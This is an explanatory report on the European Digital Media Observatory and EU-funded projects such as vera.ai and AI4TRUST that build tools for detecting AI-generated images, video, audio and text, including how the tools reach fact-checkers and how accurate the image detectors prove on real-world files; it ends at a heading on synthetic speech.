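# The European Digital Media Observatory and EU-funded tools for detecting AI-generated media

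## What EDMO is and how it works with EU research projects

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) is an EU-funded network of fact-checkers, academic researchers and media-literacy organisations that studies and counters online disinformation. A central team at the European University Institute in Florence coordinates the network, and fifteen national or multinational hubs do its work in individual countries. A separate group of EU-funded research projects develops tools for recognising AI-generated images, video, audio and text. EDMO has cooperated with these projects since 2023.

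### Origins, funding and hubs

EDMO started work on 1 June 2020, two years after the European Commission set out a strategy against online disinformation. EU Reporter's *Understanding and fighting disinformation* put the initial funding at €2.5 million. It named four members of the founding consortium: the European University Institute, the Greek technology company Athens Technology Center (ATC), Aarhus University in Denmark, and the Italian fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica.

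A second phase brought €4 million and ran until the first half of 2025. EDMO's *Second mandate for the European Digital Media Observatory on disinformation in Europe* lists the University of Amsterdam, the Belgian Media & Learning Association and the Fondation Euractiv as new members. The budget shrank again for the third phase, for which the European Commission's *Commission launches call for the continuation of the European Digital Media Observatory* (2025) offered at most €2.56 million. The consortium is also smaller. ATC's *EDMO III* lists the European University Institute, Pagella Politica, ATC, the Media & Learning Association and the think tank Globsec. It also describes a change of purpose, with EDMO spending less effort on building a network and more on monitoring, early warning and joint investigations, especially during elections and crises.

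The hubs have separate, larger grants. The first eight received more than €11 million, according to the European Commission's *Eight proposals selected to become the first hubs* (2021), and EDMO reported about €8 million for six more, which began work in 2023. The fifteenth, FACT, joined in July 2025 to work on Ukraine and Moldova. The hubs now cover all 27 EU member states, Norway, Moldova and Ukraine. EDMO says each hub analyses disinformation campaigns in its area, organises media-literacy activities and helps national authorities monitor online platforms. The Commission funds EDMO and the hubs, and describes them as independent of any national or EU authority.

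During EDMO's second phase, ATC built a repository where fact-checkers can search the hubs' fact-checks, and gave EDMO's users access to Truly Media, a web platform on which several people can verify the same item together. EDMO also runs training sessions and publishes a monthly report on the false stories that its fact-checkers have found. More than forty organisations contributed to EDMO's October 2026 report, *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026). Its list of the five most widely circulated false stories in Europe gives some idea of how much AI-generated material fact-checkers now encounter. One story consisted of AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet. Another, about Ukrainians taken to the front by force, relied on content that was either misleading or AI-generated. The other three, including one about immigrant women queuing for free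 childcare in Amsterdam, are listed only as misleading content. Even a perfect detector of AI-generated media would therefore have helped with only some of these stories.

### The vocabulary of detection

*Synthetic media* are images, audio, video or text that an AI system has generated. A *deepfake* is synthetic or AI-altered media that shows a person doing or saying something they did not, for example by face swapping, lip-syncing or voice cloning. A *detector* is a program that scores how closely a file resembles synthetic media, often on a scale from 0 to 1. The *detection threshold* is the score above which a file counts as "AI-generated". With a threshold of 0.70, an image that scores 0.72 counts as AI-generated and one that scores 0.68 does not.

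Three measures describe how well a detector works. *Recall* is the share of fake items that it flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of real items that it wrongly flags as fake. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are fake. Raising the threshold for flagging an item normally reduces false positives but causes the detector to miss more fakes.

Precision depends on how common fakes are among the items checked. Suppose an imaginary detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% checks 1,000 images. If 500 of them are fake, it flags 400 fakes and 25 real images, so 94% of its flags are right. If only 20 are fake, it flags 16 fakes and 49 real images, so only about 25% of its flags are right. A laboratory test on a balanced set of files can therefore make a detector's flags look much more reliable than they would be in a newsroom where most of the material checked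 is genuine.

### The cluster projects

EDMO calls the research projects the "AI Against Disinformation" cluster. Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme since 2021, funds most of them. EDMO's *"AI Against Disinformation" Cluster* gives the number of projects as six but lists seven: vera.ai, AI4TRUST, TITAN, AI4Media, AI-CODE, AI4Debunk and ELLIOT. EU DisinfoLab's *'AI Against Disinformation' cluster* lists six, without ELLIOT, so EDMO most likely added ELLIOT later and didn't update the number.

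Vera.ai, short for "VERification Assisted by Artificial Intelligence", is the project that matters most for detection. It ran from September 2022 to the end of October 2025. The Information Technologies Institute in Greece coordinated fourteen partners, including the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), the news agency AFP, the European Broadcasting Union and EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit organisation that studies disinformation. They set out to build tools to help journalists and fact-checkers detect deepfakes and other manipulated content, retrieve evidence about suspicious items and trace coordinated campaigns. DW Innovation's *Completing vera.ai* counts 23 tools and services that the project created or improved. The improved ones include Truly Media and the Verification Plugin, a free browser extension. The project also worked on the Database of Known Fakes. According to DW Innovation,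 the partners never meant every result to become a finished product, because advancing the research was equally important. By mid-September 2025 they had produced 89 scientific publications.

AI4TRUST started from a different problem, which is that people cannot read everything that appears online. From January 2023 to February 2026, its seventeen partners, led by the Italian research foundation Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK), built a platform to monitor social media and news in almost real time and pass high-risk items to human experts. The EU contributed €5.95 million, according to FBK's *AI4TRUST*, more than EDMO's central team received for its whole second phase. The project could not get access to data from X and Meta, according to its final-period summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, so the partners collected material from YouTube, Telegram, Bluesky and online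 news instead. They gathered more than a billion entries, including 700 million Bluesky messages. Even so, a warning system without a regular supply of posts from Facebook, Instagram or X has a large gap, because many false stories spread on those platforms. The finished platform is a minimum viable product, an early version with the essential functions. It includes deepfake detection for video and audio, searches for earlier copies of a video, and a component that combines the outputs of six AI tools to sort items by how urgently someone should look at them.

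AI4Media was older, larger and less concerned with disinformation. Its *Final report on dissemination and communication activities* (2024) says that it started on 1 September 2020 and lasted 48 months. Its funding came from Horizon 2020, the predecessor of Horizon Europe. Idiap's *A European Excellence Centre for Media, Society and Democracy* lists nine universities, nine research centres and twelve industrial partners in the consortium. They aimed to create a centre of excellence with basic research on AI for the media sector, exchange programmes and a shared doctoral programme. For verification, one of several use cases, DW and ATC built a laboratory version of Truly Media, in which DW journalists tried out new AI components from four research institutes. They had not released this version when the project ended, but DW Innovation's *Wrapping Up AI4MEDIA* traces results from the project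 into vera.ai, AI-CODE and the regular Truly Media platform. AI4Media's contribution to fact-checking is therefore mostly indirect, and it would be hard to say which part of a current tool came from it.

The other four projects are less directly concerned with detecting synthetic media, or have not finished. TITAN made a chatbot that coaches citizens to question what they read online. AI-CODE develops services that teach media professionals to use generative AI well. AI4Debunk plans four interfaces for the public, including a browser plug-in and a phone app. ELLIOT works on open foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models), and one of its use cases will apply them to live fact-checking during broadcasts.

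### What the link consists of

The cooperation began with a conference on 29 June 2023 at the broadcaster VRT in Brussels. Four projects, vera.ai, AI4TRUST, AI4Media and TITAN, hosted about 90 participants together with the Commission. EDMO then announced that its community and hubs had "started cooperation" with the projects. At first this consisted of a series of discussions about research obstacles and possible joint action, which EDMO's partner Media & Learning described in *Four EU-funded projects on AI and disinformation in dialogue with EDMO*. Members of the four projects also co-wrote a white paper on generative AI and disinformation.

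Six projects held a second Brussels conference on 19 June 2024, with about 60 participants. EDMO's role is clearer at the third, on 2 December 2025, where Paolo Cesarini of EDMO moderated the opening discussion. AI4TRUST, TITAN, AI-CODE and AI4Debunk demonstrated their tools later that day. *Meet the Future of AI* (2026), EDMO's summary of the event, reports that Marie Bohner of AFP warned against relying uncritically on AI tools.

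In *Dissemination and Outreach Activities Report*, vera.ai's own account of its outreach, Spangenberg and Gentil (2025) mention a series of EDMO coordination meetings and training events at which partners presented methods and tools. Their examples are the Verification Plugin, a program called CoorTweet, and the detection of "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", meaning groups of accounts that secretly act together. Only the plugin bears on synthetic media. Spangenberg and Gentil also report strong cooperation with EDMO's hubs through panels, workshops on methods and shared campaigns about threats in particular countries, but they don't name the hubs or say how many activities there were.

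vera.ai planned from the start to use EDMO in two ways, according to its project description on CORDIS. Material that people verified in the plugin and on the "Truly Media/EDMO platform" was to supply the AI models with real cases. EDMO and seven of its hubs were also to provide outside testers, alongside journalists and fact-checkers from the project's own partners. This is a more substantial tie than a conference because it would give fact-checkers some influence on what the researchers built. However, the description covers only what was planned, so it does not show how many testers eventually came from EDMO.

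The most recent addition is *Tools for Countering Disinformation*, a repository on EDMO's website. Visitors can browse tools from the cluster projects by content type, professional role and form of access. EDMO last updated the page on 27 October 2026, a year after vera.ai ended. The catalogue is probably more useful than joint events for a fact-checker who has never heard of a particular research project.

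Part of the link between EDMO and the research projects needs no formal cooperation, because some organisations work with both. The clearest example is ATC, which has belonged to EDMO's consortium in all three phases and runs the observatory's technical infrastructure. ATC was also a partner in vera.ai and worked with DW on the AI4Media version of Truly Media, a platform the two organisations develop together. Antonis Ramfos of ATC presented TITAN at the December 2025 conference. AFP contributes to EDMO's monthly fact-checking reports and helped to validate vera.ai's results.

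The overlap is useful because a company that takes part in the research and also maintains the platform can move a detector from one to the other without first finding a customer. But it also means that many of the people who report on the tools' success have a stake in them, so readers have reason to treat their reports with some caution.

### What the outreach figures measure

Spangenberg and Gentil both work for vera.ai partners, Spangenberg at DW and Gentil at EU DisinfoLab. The two internal reviewers of their report also came from partners, ATC and the Greek research centre CERTH. Spangenberg and Gentil state that the project met all its targets and far exceeded most of them. In its third year, for example, about 1,800 people took part in training events, against a target of 600. The total over all three years was about 4,290, against a target of 1,000.

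There is no particular reason to doubt the general size of these numbers, although the authors say they are partly estimates because nobody could count every large audience. The targets are less useful for judging the project. The consortium set them in its own proposal, and the first-year target of 100 training participants was too low to be much of a test, since the project reached about 800.

The figures show that vera.ai was active and reached people outside the laboratory, but not what those people did afterwards. A journalist who attended a session counts as one participant whether she now uses a detector every day, tried it once and gave up, or trusted a wrong score and published a mistake. Conference attendance is likewise evidence only of interest and contacts made.

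AI4TRUST's evaluation comes a little closer to actual use. Over three rounds, 206 people tried the platform, including media professionals, fact-checkers, policy experts and students, and the developers revised 86 requirements during the evaluation. This is evidence that users influenced the design. The summary on CORDIS doesn't compare their work with and without the platform, so it doesn't show whether the platform helped them catch more fakes or catch them sooner.

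After the vera.ai project had ended, its coordinator, Akis Papadopoulos, said in CORDIS's *Boosting societal resilience with trustworthy AI tools* that the strongest impact "is expected in journalism and fact-checking", where the tools "will help to enhance speed, accuracy and credibility". Testing these forecasts would require comparing the errors fact-checkers make, or the hours they spend on a case, with and without the tools. None of vera.ai's outreach targets covered errors or time spent.

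## How detection tools reach fact-checkers

A detector usually starts as code that only a few researchers can run. To be useful in a newsroom, it has to be available in a program that fact-checkers already use. The two main programs for vera.ai's detectors are Truly Media, the shared platform that EDMO offers, and the Verification Plugin, the browser extension that AFP maintains.

### Truly Media and its users

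ATC and Deutsche Welle developed Truly Media with funding from Google. It later became a commercial product for which organisations buy a licence, as Deutsche Welle announced in *Truly Media beta has crossed the finishing line*. EDMO adopted it in September 2020, when Amnesty International and the German broadcaster ZDF were already using it. ATC's press release, *Truly Media verification platform was selected by the European Digital Media Observatory* (2020), calls this a selection, but ATC belonged to the EDMO consortium and was in effect supplying its own platform. ATC planned to add features for EDMO, and the first example it gave was deepfake detection.

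ATC remains EDMO's technical partner. According to ATC's *EDMO II*, the company also manages EDMO's public website and has built AI software that extracts recurring false stories from the repository of fact-checks and charts them by topic and country.

Access through EDMO is free, but researchers have to apply. A committee of outside experts assesses each application and sends a recommendation to EDMO's Advisory Council, which decides. ATC then sets up accounts for successful applicants. Those who are rejected learn which criteria they failed. Free access probably matters most to small organisations and individual researchers, because ATC aims the commercial product at medium-sized and large media companies.

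### From a lead to a verdict

Suppose a fact-checker hears of a video said to show a bridge collapsing in Lyon last night. She starts in Truly Media's search panel, which passes her keywords to Google, Facebook, YouTube and other sites. She also searches existing fact-checks in case someone has already checked the story. Then she adds the video's link to a *Collection*, a shared folder where her team sees every change immediately.

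Next she extracts keyframes, still images that represent the video's scenes, and searches Google, Yandex and TinEye for earlier copies. If a frame turns up in a 2019 news report from another country, the footage is almost certainly real but miscaptioned. If the search finds nothing, a colleague can compare the bridge with Google Maps and Street View, save the coordinates, and check whether the weather in the video matches the records for that night.

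The team enters its findings in a checklist modelled on the work of investigative journalists. Whoever is editing the checklist can lock it, a feature ATC added because colleagues who typed at the same time sometimes overwrote each other's work. The video's status is raw or pending until someone marks it as verified, fake or unclear.

No step in this sequence requires a detector of synthetic media. EDMO says automated verification "may never become possible" and describes the platform as an aid to the "human in the loop". The software therefore gathers evidence and helps people share it, while a person decides on the status. A detector's score is one more piece of evidence, read alongside the search results and the location check. This arrangement is sensible for the Lyon video, because a detector could correctly give real footage from 2019 a low score and the story would still be false.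 However, a fact-checker in a hurry can still base the status on the score alone.

### Connecting an outside detector

Truly Media can offer a detector that runs on its developers' server, provided that they give it an application programming interface (API), a web address through which other programs can send requests and receive answers. EDMO also requires an encrypted connection and a way to verify the identity of both programs. If a service has no API, Truly Media can collect data from the service's database or news feed instead.

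In the final report on vera.ai's tools, *AI-enhanced Verification Tools for Professionals/DBKF final release and integration with AI platforms*, Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues (2025) explain that many connected services could not process media on sites such as YouTube or Facebook. ATC therefore built a service that downloads the video and extracts its sound. For a speech check, Truly Media starts the analysis and checks at regular intervals whether the detector has finished. It then stores the result, so repeat requests for the same file need no new analysis, and displays the recording as a waveform with coloured segments.

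With this arrangement, a research institute can improve its model without ATC having to install anything. But ATC depends on programs it can't inspect or repair. Teyssou and colleagues list slow responses, downtime and unexpected changes as practical risks. When the Greek research centre CERTH changed the API of its deepfake video detector, ATC had to adapt Truly Media. ATC also removed an older algorithm for face reenactment, in which software makes one person's face copy another's expressions. A smaller risk is that stored scores from an old model can remain after an update unless ATC clears them.

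### What vera.ai added, and for whom

ATC connected three new services to Truly Media in the last eighteen months of vera.ai:

- **Machine-generated text detection**, from the Slovak institute KInIT, gives a probability from 0 to 100% that a machine wrote an article or a chosen excerpt. ATC added a program that first removes menus and other clutter from the web page, because testers found that the extracted text was often too messy.
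- **Keyframe selection and enhancement**, from CERTH, picks representative frames and sharpens faces and writing in them. A timeline shows where in the video each frame occurs.
- **Synthetic speech detection**, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IDMT, scores each segment of a recording separately, which can help when only part of it is fake.

This list omits image and video detection because ATC had already connected them. IBC's *Truly Media*, which announced a session at a 2024 trade show, advertised a demonstration with a deepfake image of Donald Trump and a deepfake video of Joe Biden. In the project's final period, ATC updated the video detector and added six newer image models.

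It is harder to establish who can use these detectors. In June 2025, Tsabouraki presented all five services on ATC's behalf under the label "vera.ai demonstrator" (*vera.ai results integrated in Truly Media*). In September, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) published its own list of where each tool was available (*And that's a wrap!*, 2025).

| Service | Truly Media demonstrator, June 2025 (Tsabouraki) | Truly Media, September 2025 (EBU) | Verification Plugin, September 2025 (EBU) |
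|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deepfake video | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Synthetic speech | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Machine-generated text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keyframe selection | Yes | Yes | Not listed |

The EBU's list omits Truly Media's deepfake video detector, but this is weak evidence that ATC had withdrawn it. The list also omits the Plugin's keyframe selection feature, which AFP had already integrated, according to Teyssou and colleagues.

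Teyssou and colleagues state early in their report that the integrated components are available to EDMO's members through Truly Media. Later they write that ATC and Deutsche Welle "will explore the feasibility" of moving sufficiently mature components into the production version, which ordinary customers use. Anyone who wants to test vera.ai's functions has to contact ATC. Both statements can be true if EDMO's members had access to the demonstrator while the production version still lacked the detectors, which was most likely the case as of September 2025.

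According to EDMO's *Connected Horizon Europe Projects*, as it stood in July 2026, Truly Media "is currently integrating" vera.ai's latest tools, though EDMO may not have updated the page. The evidence confirms image, video and speech detection only for people with test access. EDMO's ordinary users had the shared workspace, the searches and the checklist, but it was still unclear whether they had the deepfake detection that ATC had announced for EDMO almost six years earlier.

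Even when the technical connection works, a research detector can't enter a commercial product until its owners and ATC agree on licences, fees, hosting and how reliable the service must be. There is a precedent in AI4Media, whose partners were testing eight services in their laboratory version of Truly Media by early 2024. AI4Media's *Eight new AI services to support future media verification work* (2024) lists a deepfake video detector and two synthetic audio detectors among them. ATC and Deutsche Welle were testing the services both in verification work and against business requirements.

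### The Verification Plugin

The second route, the Verification Plugin, is much more open. It has existed since July 2017, and anyone with Chrome can install it for free. Teyssou and colleagues report 150,000 active users a week in early September 2025, and DW Innovation puts the number at more than 160,000 in early 2026. These figures cover the whole extension, including simple tools such as a magnifier, so they don't show how many people use a detector.

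Some advanced tools require registration, which Media & Learning's *vera.ai* describes as free for journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. AFP releases new detection models in stages. Its own team first tests them for faults, and then members of the vera.ai consortium evaluate them. Models that do well go to beta testers and registered users before a wider release. For example, AFP added the current deepfake video model in June 2025, consortium members evaluated it, and it became the Plugin's standard model in mid-August.

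Newer models for detecting AI-generated images took longer to reach fact-checkers. AFP added five of them to its program between February and June 2025 for evaluation only, and in September it was still comparing models to decide which to release. Meanwhile, ATC had connected the same five to Truly Media. AFP's program and Truly Media could therefore give different scores for the same image, even though both offer "the vera.ai detector".

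AFP's main reason for the caution is false positives, since users who see a detector flag real photographs soon stop trusting it. The risk is greater because the Plugin runs several models on each image and shows the "best" score, presumably the highest, on a gauge. If so, each extra model may catch more fakes but may also flag more real photographs. Five models that each wrongly flag 2% of real images would together flag 10% of them if no two erred on the same image.

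Testing also showed that the older models worked only with JPG and PNG files, so their scores for WebP images, a common format on the web, were meaningless. The research teams trained the newer models on WebP as well.

Since August 2025, the image detector has also read C2PA metadata, a signed record of a file's origin that some AI image generators attach to their output. Fact-checkers had asked for this feature during the evaluations. If a file has not been modified, this record can be much clearer evidence than a detector's estimate.

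### Matching a degraded copy to an earlier detection

Images often lose quality as people share them, and a degraded copy can get a lower detection score. The Plugin therefore keeps a store of earlier detections that scored 0.70 or more, which counts as strong evidence that an image is synthetic. For example, an AI-generated picture of a flooded airport might score 0.91. If another user submits a blurry screenshot of it a week later and that scores only 0.35, the Plugin searches the store for similar images, finds the first copy and displays its score. The second user then learns that a better copy looked synthetic.

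The same mechanism can spread a mistake. If a model wrongly gives a real photograph a score of 0.80, the Plugin stores that result too and may show it to everyone who later checks a similar picture. Teyssou and colleagues call this problem only partially resolved. AFP's main precaution is to deploy only models that had low false positive rates in its own evaluations. It is also considering ways for users to report errors so that it can delete bad entries.

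Low false positive rates may not be enough, because visual similarity doesn't show which image came first. Someone could run a genuine photograph through an AI enhancement tool and upload the result, which would correctly get a high score. A fact-checker who later submits the original might see that score beside it and draw the wrong conclusion.

### The Database of Known Fakes

The Database of Known Fakes also helps users find earlier work on the same material, but it relies on people's fact-checks instead of detection scores. Its developer, the company Ontotext, had collected about 190,500 claims by late August 2025, almost 42,000 of them from AFP. Users can search by words, concepts or similar images. The Plugin's Verification Assistant automatically compares a web page's text with the database and warns the user of matches. This can help when old footage has a new caption, as in the Lyon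 example.

The database covers almost 60% of the organisations in EDMO's fact-checking community. Ontotext gathered some of the claims through a Google service that doesn't supply the full review or links to the evidence, so a fact-checker who finds a match sometimes learns only that a named organisation has examined the claim.

### Integrations and upkeep

Vera.ai aimed to integrate more than 10 new or improved AI components into Truly Media and the Plugin. Teyssou and colleagues count 23 components and 30 integrations, because some components went into more than one tool. This is good evidence that the partners got research code to work inside other programs, a step at which such projects often fail. The count is poor evidence of use, though, because it includes improvements to old components as well as new ones and doesn't separate tools open to everyone from those only testers can reach.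 AFP records how people use the Plugin's individual tools, so it could probably fill part of this gap, but the report doesn't break down use by tool.

Different organisations are now responsible for different tools. AFP maintains the Plugin and intends to keep it free. The University of Sheffield has promised to support the Verification Assistant for at least three years after the vera.ai project, but needs new grants to develop it further. ATC and Deutsche Welle co-own Truly Media and are rebuilding it, and they plan to move the vera.ai components into the new version. Ontotext plans to keep a public copy of the Database of Known Fakes with "selected content", partly to show its technology to potential customers. CORDIS reports that partners have continued to support and improve the tools since vera.ai ended.

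These commitments describe the programs that fact-checkers see more specifically than the detection models behind them. Many of the models run on research partners' servers and need retraining as new image and voice generators appear. ATC, Deutsche Welle and CERTH are continuing some of this work in AI-CODE. Teyssou and colleagues refer to a separate report on exploitation and sustainability for details of the longer-term plans, but it is not among the public reports listed in CORDIS's *vera.ai*, so outsiders can't easily check who has agreed to keep each detector up to date, or for how long.

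## How accurate the detectors are on files of known origin

The simplest way to measure a detector's accuracy is to run it on files of known origin and count its mistakes. AFP did this with vera.ai's image and speech detectors between late 2023 and mid-2025. *Evaluation report* (Teyssou, Porcellini and colleagues, 2025) gives the results, along with those of a larger test by Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference.

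AFP distributes many of these tools, and one of the report's two internal reviewers, Luisa Verdoliva, is from the University of Naples, whose researchers built several of the image detectors. The report still doesn't read like advertising, because it includes results poor enough to keep some models out of the public Plugin.

### AFP's image tests

AFP began with small samples, running the available models on 34 real and 33 synthetic pictures in late 2024. LDM, a detector from Naples that looks for traces of latent diffusion models, a common type of image generator, performed best. Three other models wrongly flagged four, six and nine of the real pictures, error rates that AFP considered too high for fact-checking. When AFP repeated the test with newer models in early 2025, LDM flagged no real pictures and found about half of the fakes.

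LDM did much worse in AFP's last and largest test, in mid-2025. AFP used 336 real and 535 fake JPEG pictures from TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service to which journalists and others had submitted suspicious media. LDM wrongly flagged only 3 real pictures (0.9%) but caught just 91 fakes (17%). B-Free, a newer detector from Naples, caught 358 fakes (67%) and wrongly flagged 47 real pictures (14%). A variant called DINO-multiGen caught almost as many fakes, 347 (65%), and wrongly flagged fewer real pictures, 19 (6%).

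CERTH's ITW-RINE caught 287 fakes and wrongly flagged 6 of the 336 real pictures as fake. That is a false positive rate of 1.8%, but Teyssou and colleagues report 2.6%. They also report a recall of 52.3%, but the counts work out to 53.6%. These errors don't change the detectors' ranking.

Some models returned errors for up to 22% of the files, mainly because the pictures were too small or too large. For most models, AFP calculated the rates from the full number of pictures, so it apparently counted errors as pictures not flagged. That would make both recall and the false positive rate lower than they were on the files the models could process. But errors can't explain LDM's low recall, because even if LDM had failed on 22% of the fakes, its recall on the rest would have been only about 22%.

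AFP also examined LDM's three false positives. All three pictures were pixelated, and LDM did not flag sharper early copies of one of them, a photograph of a Turkish shooter at the Paris Olympics. Teyssou and colleagues argue that the authenticity of the three pictures is unclear, so LDM may have been more precise than measured. This argument is not very convincing for the Olympic photograph, because a pixelated copy of a real photograph is the sort of file a fact-checker might receive. AFP had also not finished checking the other models' false positives, so discounting only LDM's would make the comparison unfair.

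The results also depended heavily on how AFP turned a model's output into a verdict. CERTH had introduced labels, from "weak evidence" to "very strong evidence", as an alternative to the usual score threshold of 0.70. With the labels, LDM's recall rose from 17% to 53%, and its false positives rose from 3 to 17 (or to 27, if the printed percentage is right and the count is wrong). B-Free's recall fell from 67% to 55%, and its false positives fell from 47 to 19.

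### Viginum's larger test

Viginum tested the models in July and August 2025 on 1,346 fake and 1,345 real pictures, at a threshold of 0.70. The table compares its results with AFP's, recalculated here from the counts.

| Detector | Recall (AFP) | False positive rate (AFP) | Recall (Viginum) | False positive rate (Viginum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | 17% | 0.9% | 20% | 2% |
| ITW-RINE | 54% | 1.8% | 53% | 3% |
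| ITW-SPAI | 52% | 5.7% | 55% | 6% |
| B-Free | 67% | 14.0% | 66% | 14% |
| B-Free, DINO-multiGen variant | 65% | 5.7% | 65% | 5% |
| B-Free, SigLIP variant | 59% | 16.1% | 59% | 13% |

The Naples models returned an error instead of a result for 12.6% of the pictures, and the CERTH models did so for 4.3%.

Viginum was not a vera.ai partner, so its test is more independent than AFP's. The two tests' results agree closely, but this is weaker confirmation than it would be with separate images, because the tests shared many of them. AFP took its images from Deepfake-Eval-2024, a public dataset built by TrueMedia.org. Viginum used all 1,975 images in that dataset, which made up almost three quarters of Viginum's test set, and took the rest from AMMeBa, a Google collection of images used in misinformation.

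Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) built the *Deepfake-Eval-2024* dataset from media that people had flagged in 2024 as possibly AI-manipulated. It is probably harder than most test sets, since users often submitted files they couldn't judge. Seven labellers traced the files to their sources where possible, looked for signs of AI generation, and left out files they couldn't classify. They also removed images without realistic faces. Both tests therefore provide little evidence of how accurate detectors are on pictures without people, such as an AI-generated image of a flooded valley.

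Chandra and colleagues also tested detectors from other companies and researchers. One of their measures was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real file. Guessing gives 0.5. Three open-source image detectors had scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on their developers' test data, but only between 0.52 and 0.56 on Deepfake-Eval-2024.

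The best commercial image detector classified 82% of the pictures correctly, with a recall of 71%. In Viginum's test, Vera.ai's best model, DINO-multiGen, classified 79% correctly, with a recall of 65%. It was apparently not far behind the commercial detector, but the comparison is rough. Viginum added other pictures, and Chandra and colleagues published results only for the best of eight commercial models, which they had selected on the same dataset.

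They estimate that trained human analysts would be right at least 90% of the time. They infer this from how often their labellers agreed with each other, but labellers can agree on a wrong answer.

### Precision when most pictures are real

DINO-multiGen had a precision of 93% in Viginum's test, where half of the pictures were fake. If a newsroom checked 1,000 pictures, of which 100 were fake, the detector would flag 65 fakes and 45 of the 900 real pictures at the same recall and false positive rate. Only 59% of its 110 flags would be correct.

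ITW-RINE would flag 53 fakes and 27 real pictures, for a precision of 66%. It would miss 12 more fakes than DINO-multiGen but flag 18 fewer real pictures, which many editors would consider a good trade-off.

LDM rarely flags real pictures, but its flags would still be unreliable because it also finds very few fakes. It would flag 20 fakes and 18 real pictures, for a precision of about 53%. Viginum's rates are rounded to whole percentage points, so LDM's true precision could be anywhere from about 46% to 60%.

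If a detector doesn't flag a picture, that is only modest evidence that the picture is real. DINO-multiGen would leave 890 pictures unflagged, including 35 fakes, so an unflagged picture would have a 96% chance of being real, compared with 90% before the detector was run.

### Why scores fall online

Image detectors mostly look for faint statistical traces that a generator leaves in the pixels. Each resize, crop or compression can remove some of these traces. AFP saw this in November 2023 at a journalism school in Lille, where students tried to detect images that a photographer was generating in front of them. The Plugin recognised images taken directly from Midjourney and DALL-E more easily than later copies from social networks.

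In January 2024 AFP, CERTH and other partners studied such copies at a workshop at the University of Amsterdam, which led to the paper *Evolution of Detection Performance throughout the Online Lifespan of Synthetic Images* (Karageorgiou, Bammey and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected 955 versions of four fact-checked synthetic images, one of the Pope and three that people had linked to the Israel-Hamas war. They then ran twelve detectors on these and on real photographs from five public collections. With a threshold of 0.5, eight of the twelve had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on real and on fake images) of 53% or less, when guessing would give 50%. The best reached 73%.

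Karageorgiou and colleagues measured the effect of time by comparing the earliest quarter of the copies with the latest. AUC fell for ten of the twelve detectors, but the average relative drop was only 3.2%. Repeated copying therefore makes detection harder, but most of these detectors already struggled with the early copies, so it wasn't the main reason they failed. The copies came from four original images, which are too few to establish how large the effect usually is. Using the scores of earlier near-duplicates, as the Plugin now does, raised AUC by 7.8% on average, or by about 5% excluding one detector that improved by 39%.

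Part of the problem is the training data. Verdoliva and Koutlis point out in *Spotting the Unreal* (2025) that training sets often contain real photographs as JPEG files and synthetic images as PNG files. A detector can then learn to treat JPEG compression as a sign of authenticity, and so become more likely to pass a fake as real once someone saves it as a JPEG. Memes and screenshots can cause the opposite error, because some detectors react to the added text or editing and flag an image whether or not AI generated it.

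The detectors are also less accurate on WebP files. AFP took synthetic JPEG images that the models had already detected, converted them to WebP and ran models designed for that format. The scores were consistently lower, often below 0.70. Among the WebP files in Viginum's test, the WebP version of LDM found only 13% of the fakes but had no false positives. When AFP tested two experimental models in 2024, several real photographs that news websites had automatically converted to WebP triggered false positives.

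An image may also come from a generator that the detector wasn't trained on. Vera.ai's ProGAN model looks for images from generative adversarial networks, an older technology that most popular image generators no longer use. It found 1% of the fakes in Viginum's test.

### Tests on newer generators

Most of Viginum's pictures came from a dataset collected in 2024, so its results are weak evidence about generators released since then. The closest thing to an update is a study at CERTH, partly funded by AI-CODE. In *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection*, Pantsios, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested published versions of ITW-RINE and ITW-SPAI on images from 19 generators, most of them released in 2025. ITW-RINE was 72% accurate and ITW-SPAI 65%. On a separate set of images from OpenAI's GPT-4o, ITW-RINE did no better than guessing.

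ITW-SPAI's AUC on the 19 generators was 0.90, which is high for a detector with an accuracy of 65%. It usually scored fakes higher than real pictures, but the threshold of 0.5 separated them badly. A different threshold would have helped, but a fact-checker with a single suspicious picture cannot know which one to use.

Pantsios and colleagues then retrained both detectors on about 270 images from most of the generators and 2,884 images from fact-check articles, some of which they found through the Database of Known Fakes. Accuracy rose to 92% for ITW-RINE and 89% for ITW-SPAI. The test images were new, but they came from the same 19 generators as the training images, so these figures don't measure how well the detectors would perform on images from other generators.

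In another experiment, they updated ITW-RINE with material available up to March 2025 and tested it on generators released later. Accuracy rose by 13 percentage points for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and by 26 for FLUX.2, although the test had only about 31 synthetic images from each. Regular retraining seems to help with some future generators as well as those in the training data. The gains were uneven, and one later update slightly reduced average performance.

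Detectors developed outside vera.ai also show large drops in accuracy. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent detectors with accuracies above 90% on older benchmarks. Their accuracy was between 57% and 83% on images from GPT Image2, and between 72% and 81% on images from Nano Banana2. One detector flagged 81% of the real images as AI-generated.

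The new generators may not be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues included many receipts, documents and screenshots, which older benchmarks mostly lack, and they shrank every picture to 320 by 320 pixels. Their own detector, trained on half of the new dataset, scored 88% to 96%, depending on the generator and type of image. As in the CERTH study, training on similar images made a large difference.

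*VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compared 36 commercial, general-purpose and open-source models on 100 deliberately difficult images. Commercial services typically did best and open-source detectors worst, though some open-source detectors matched the best general-purpose AI models. Several models ranked the images well but had badly chosen default thresholds, as ITW-SPAI did. The sample contained 79 fakes, so a program that called everything fake would have been 79% accurate. With only 21 real images, each false positive raises a model's false positive rate by almost five percentage points.

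### Synthetic speech

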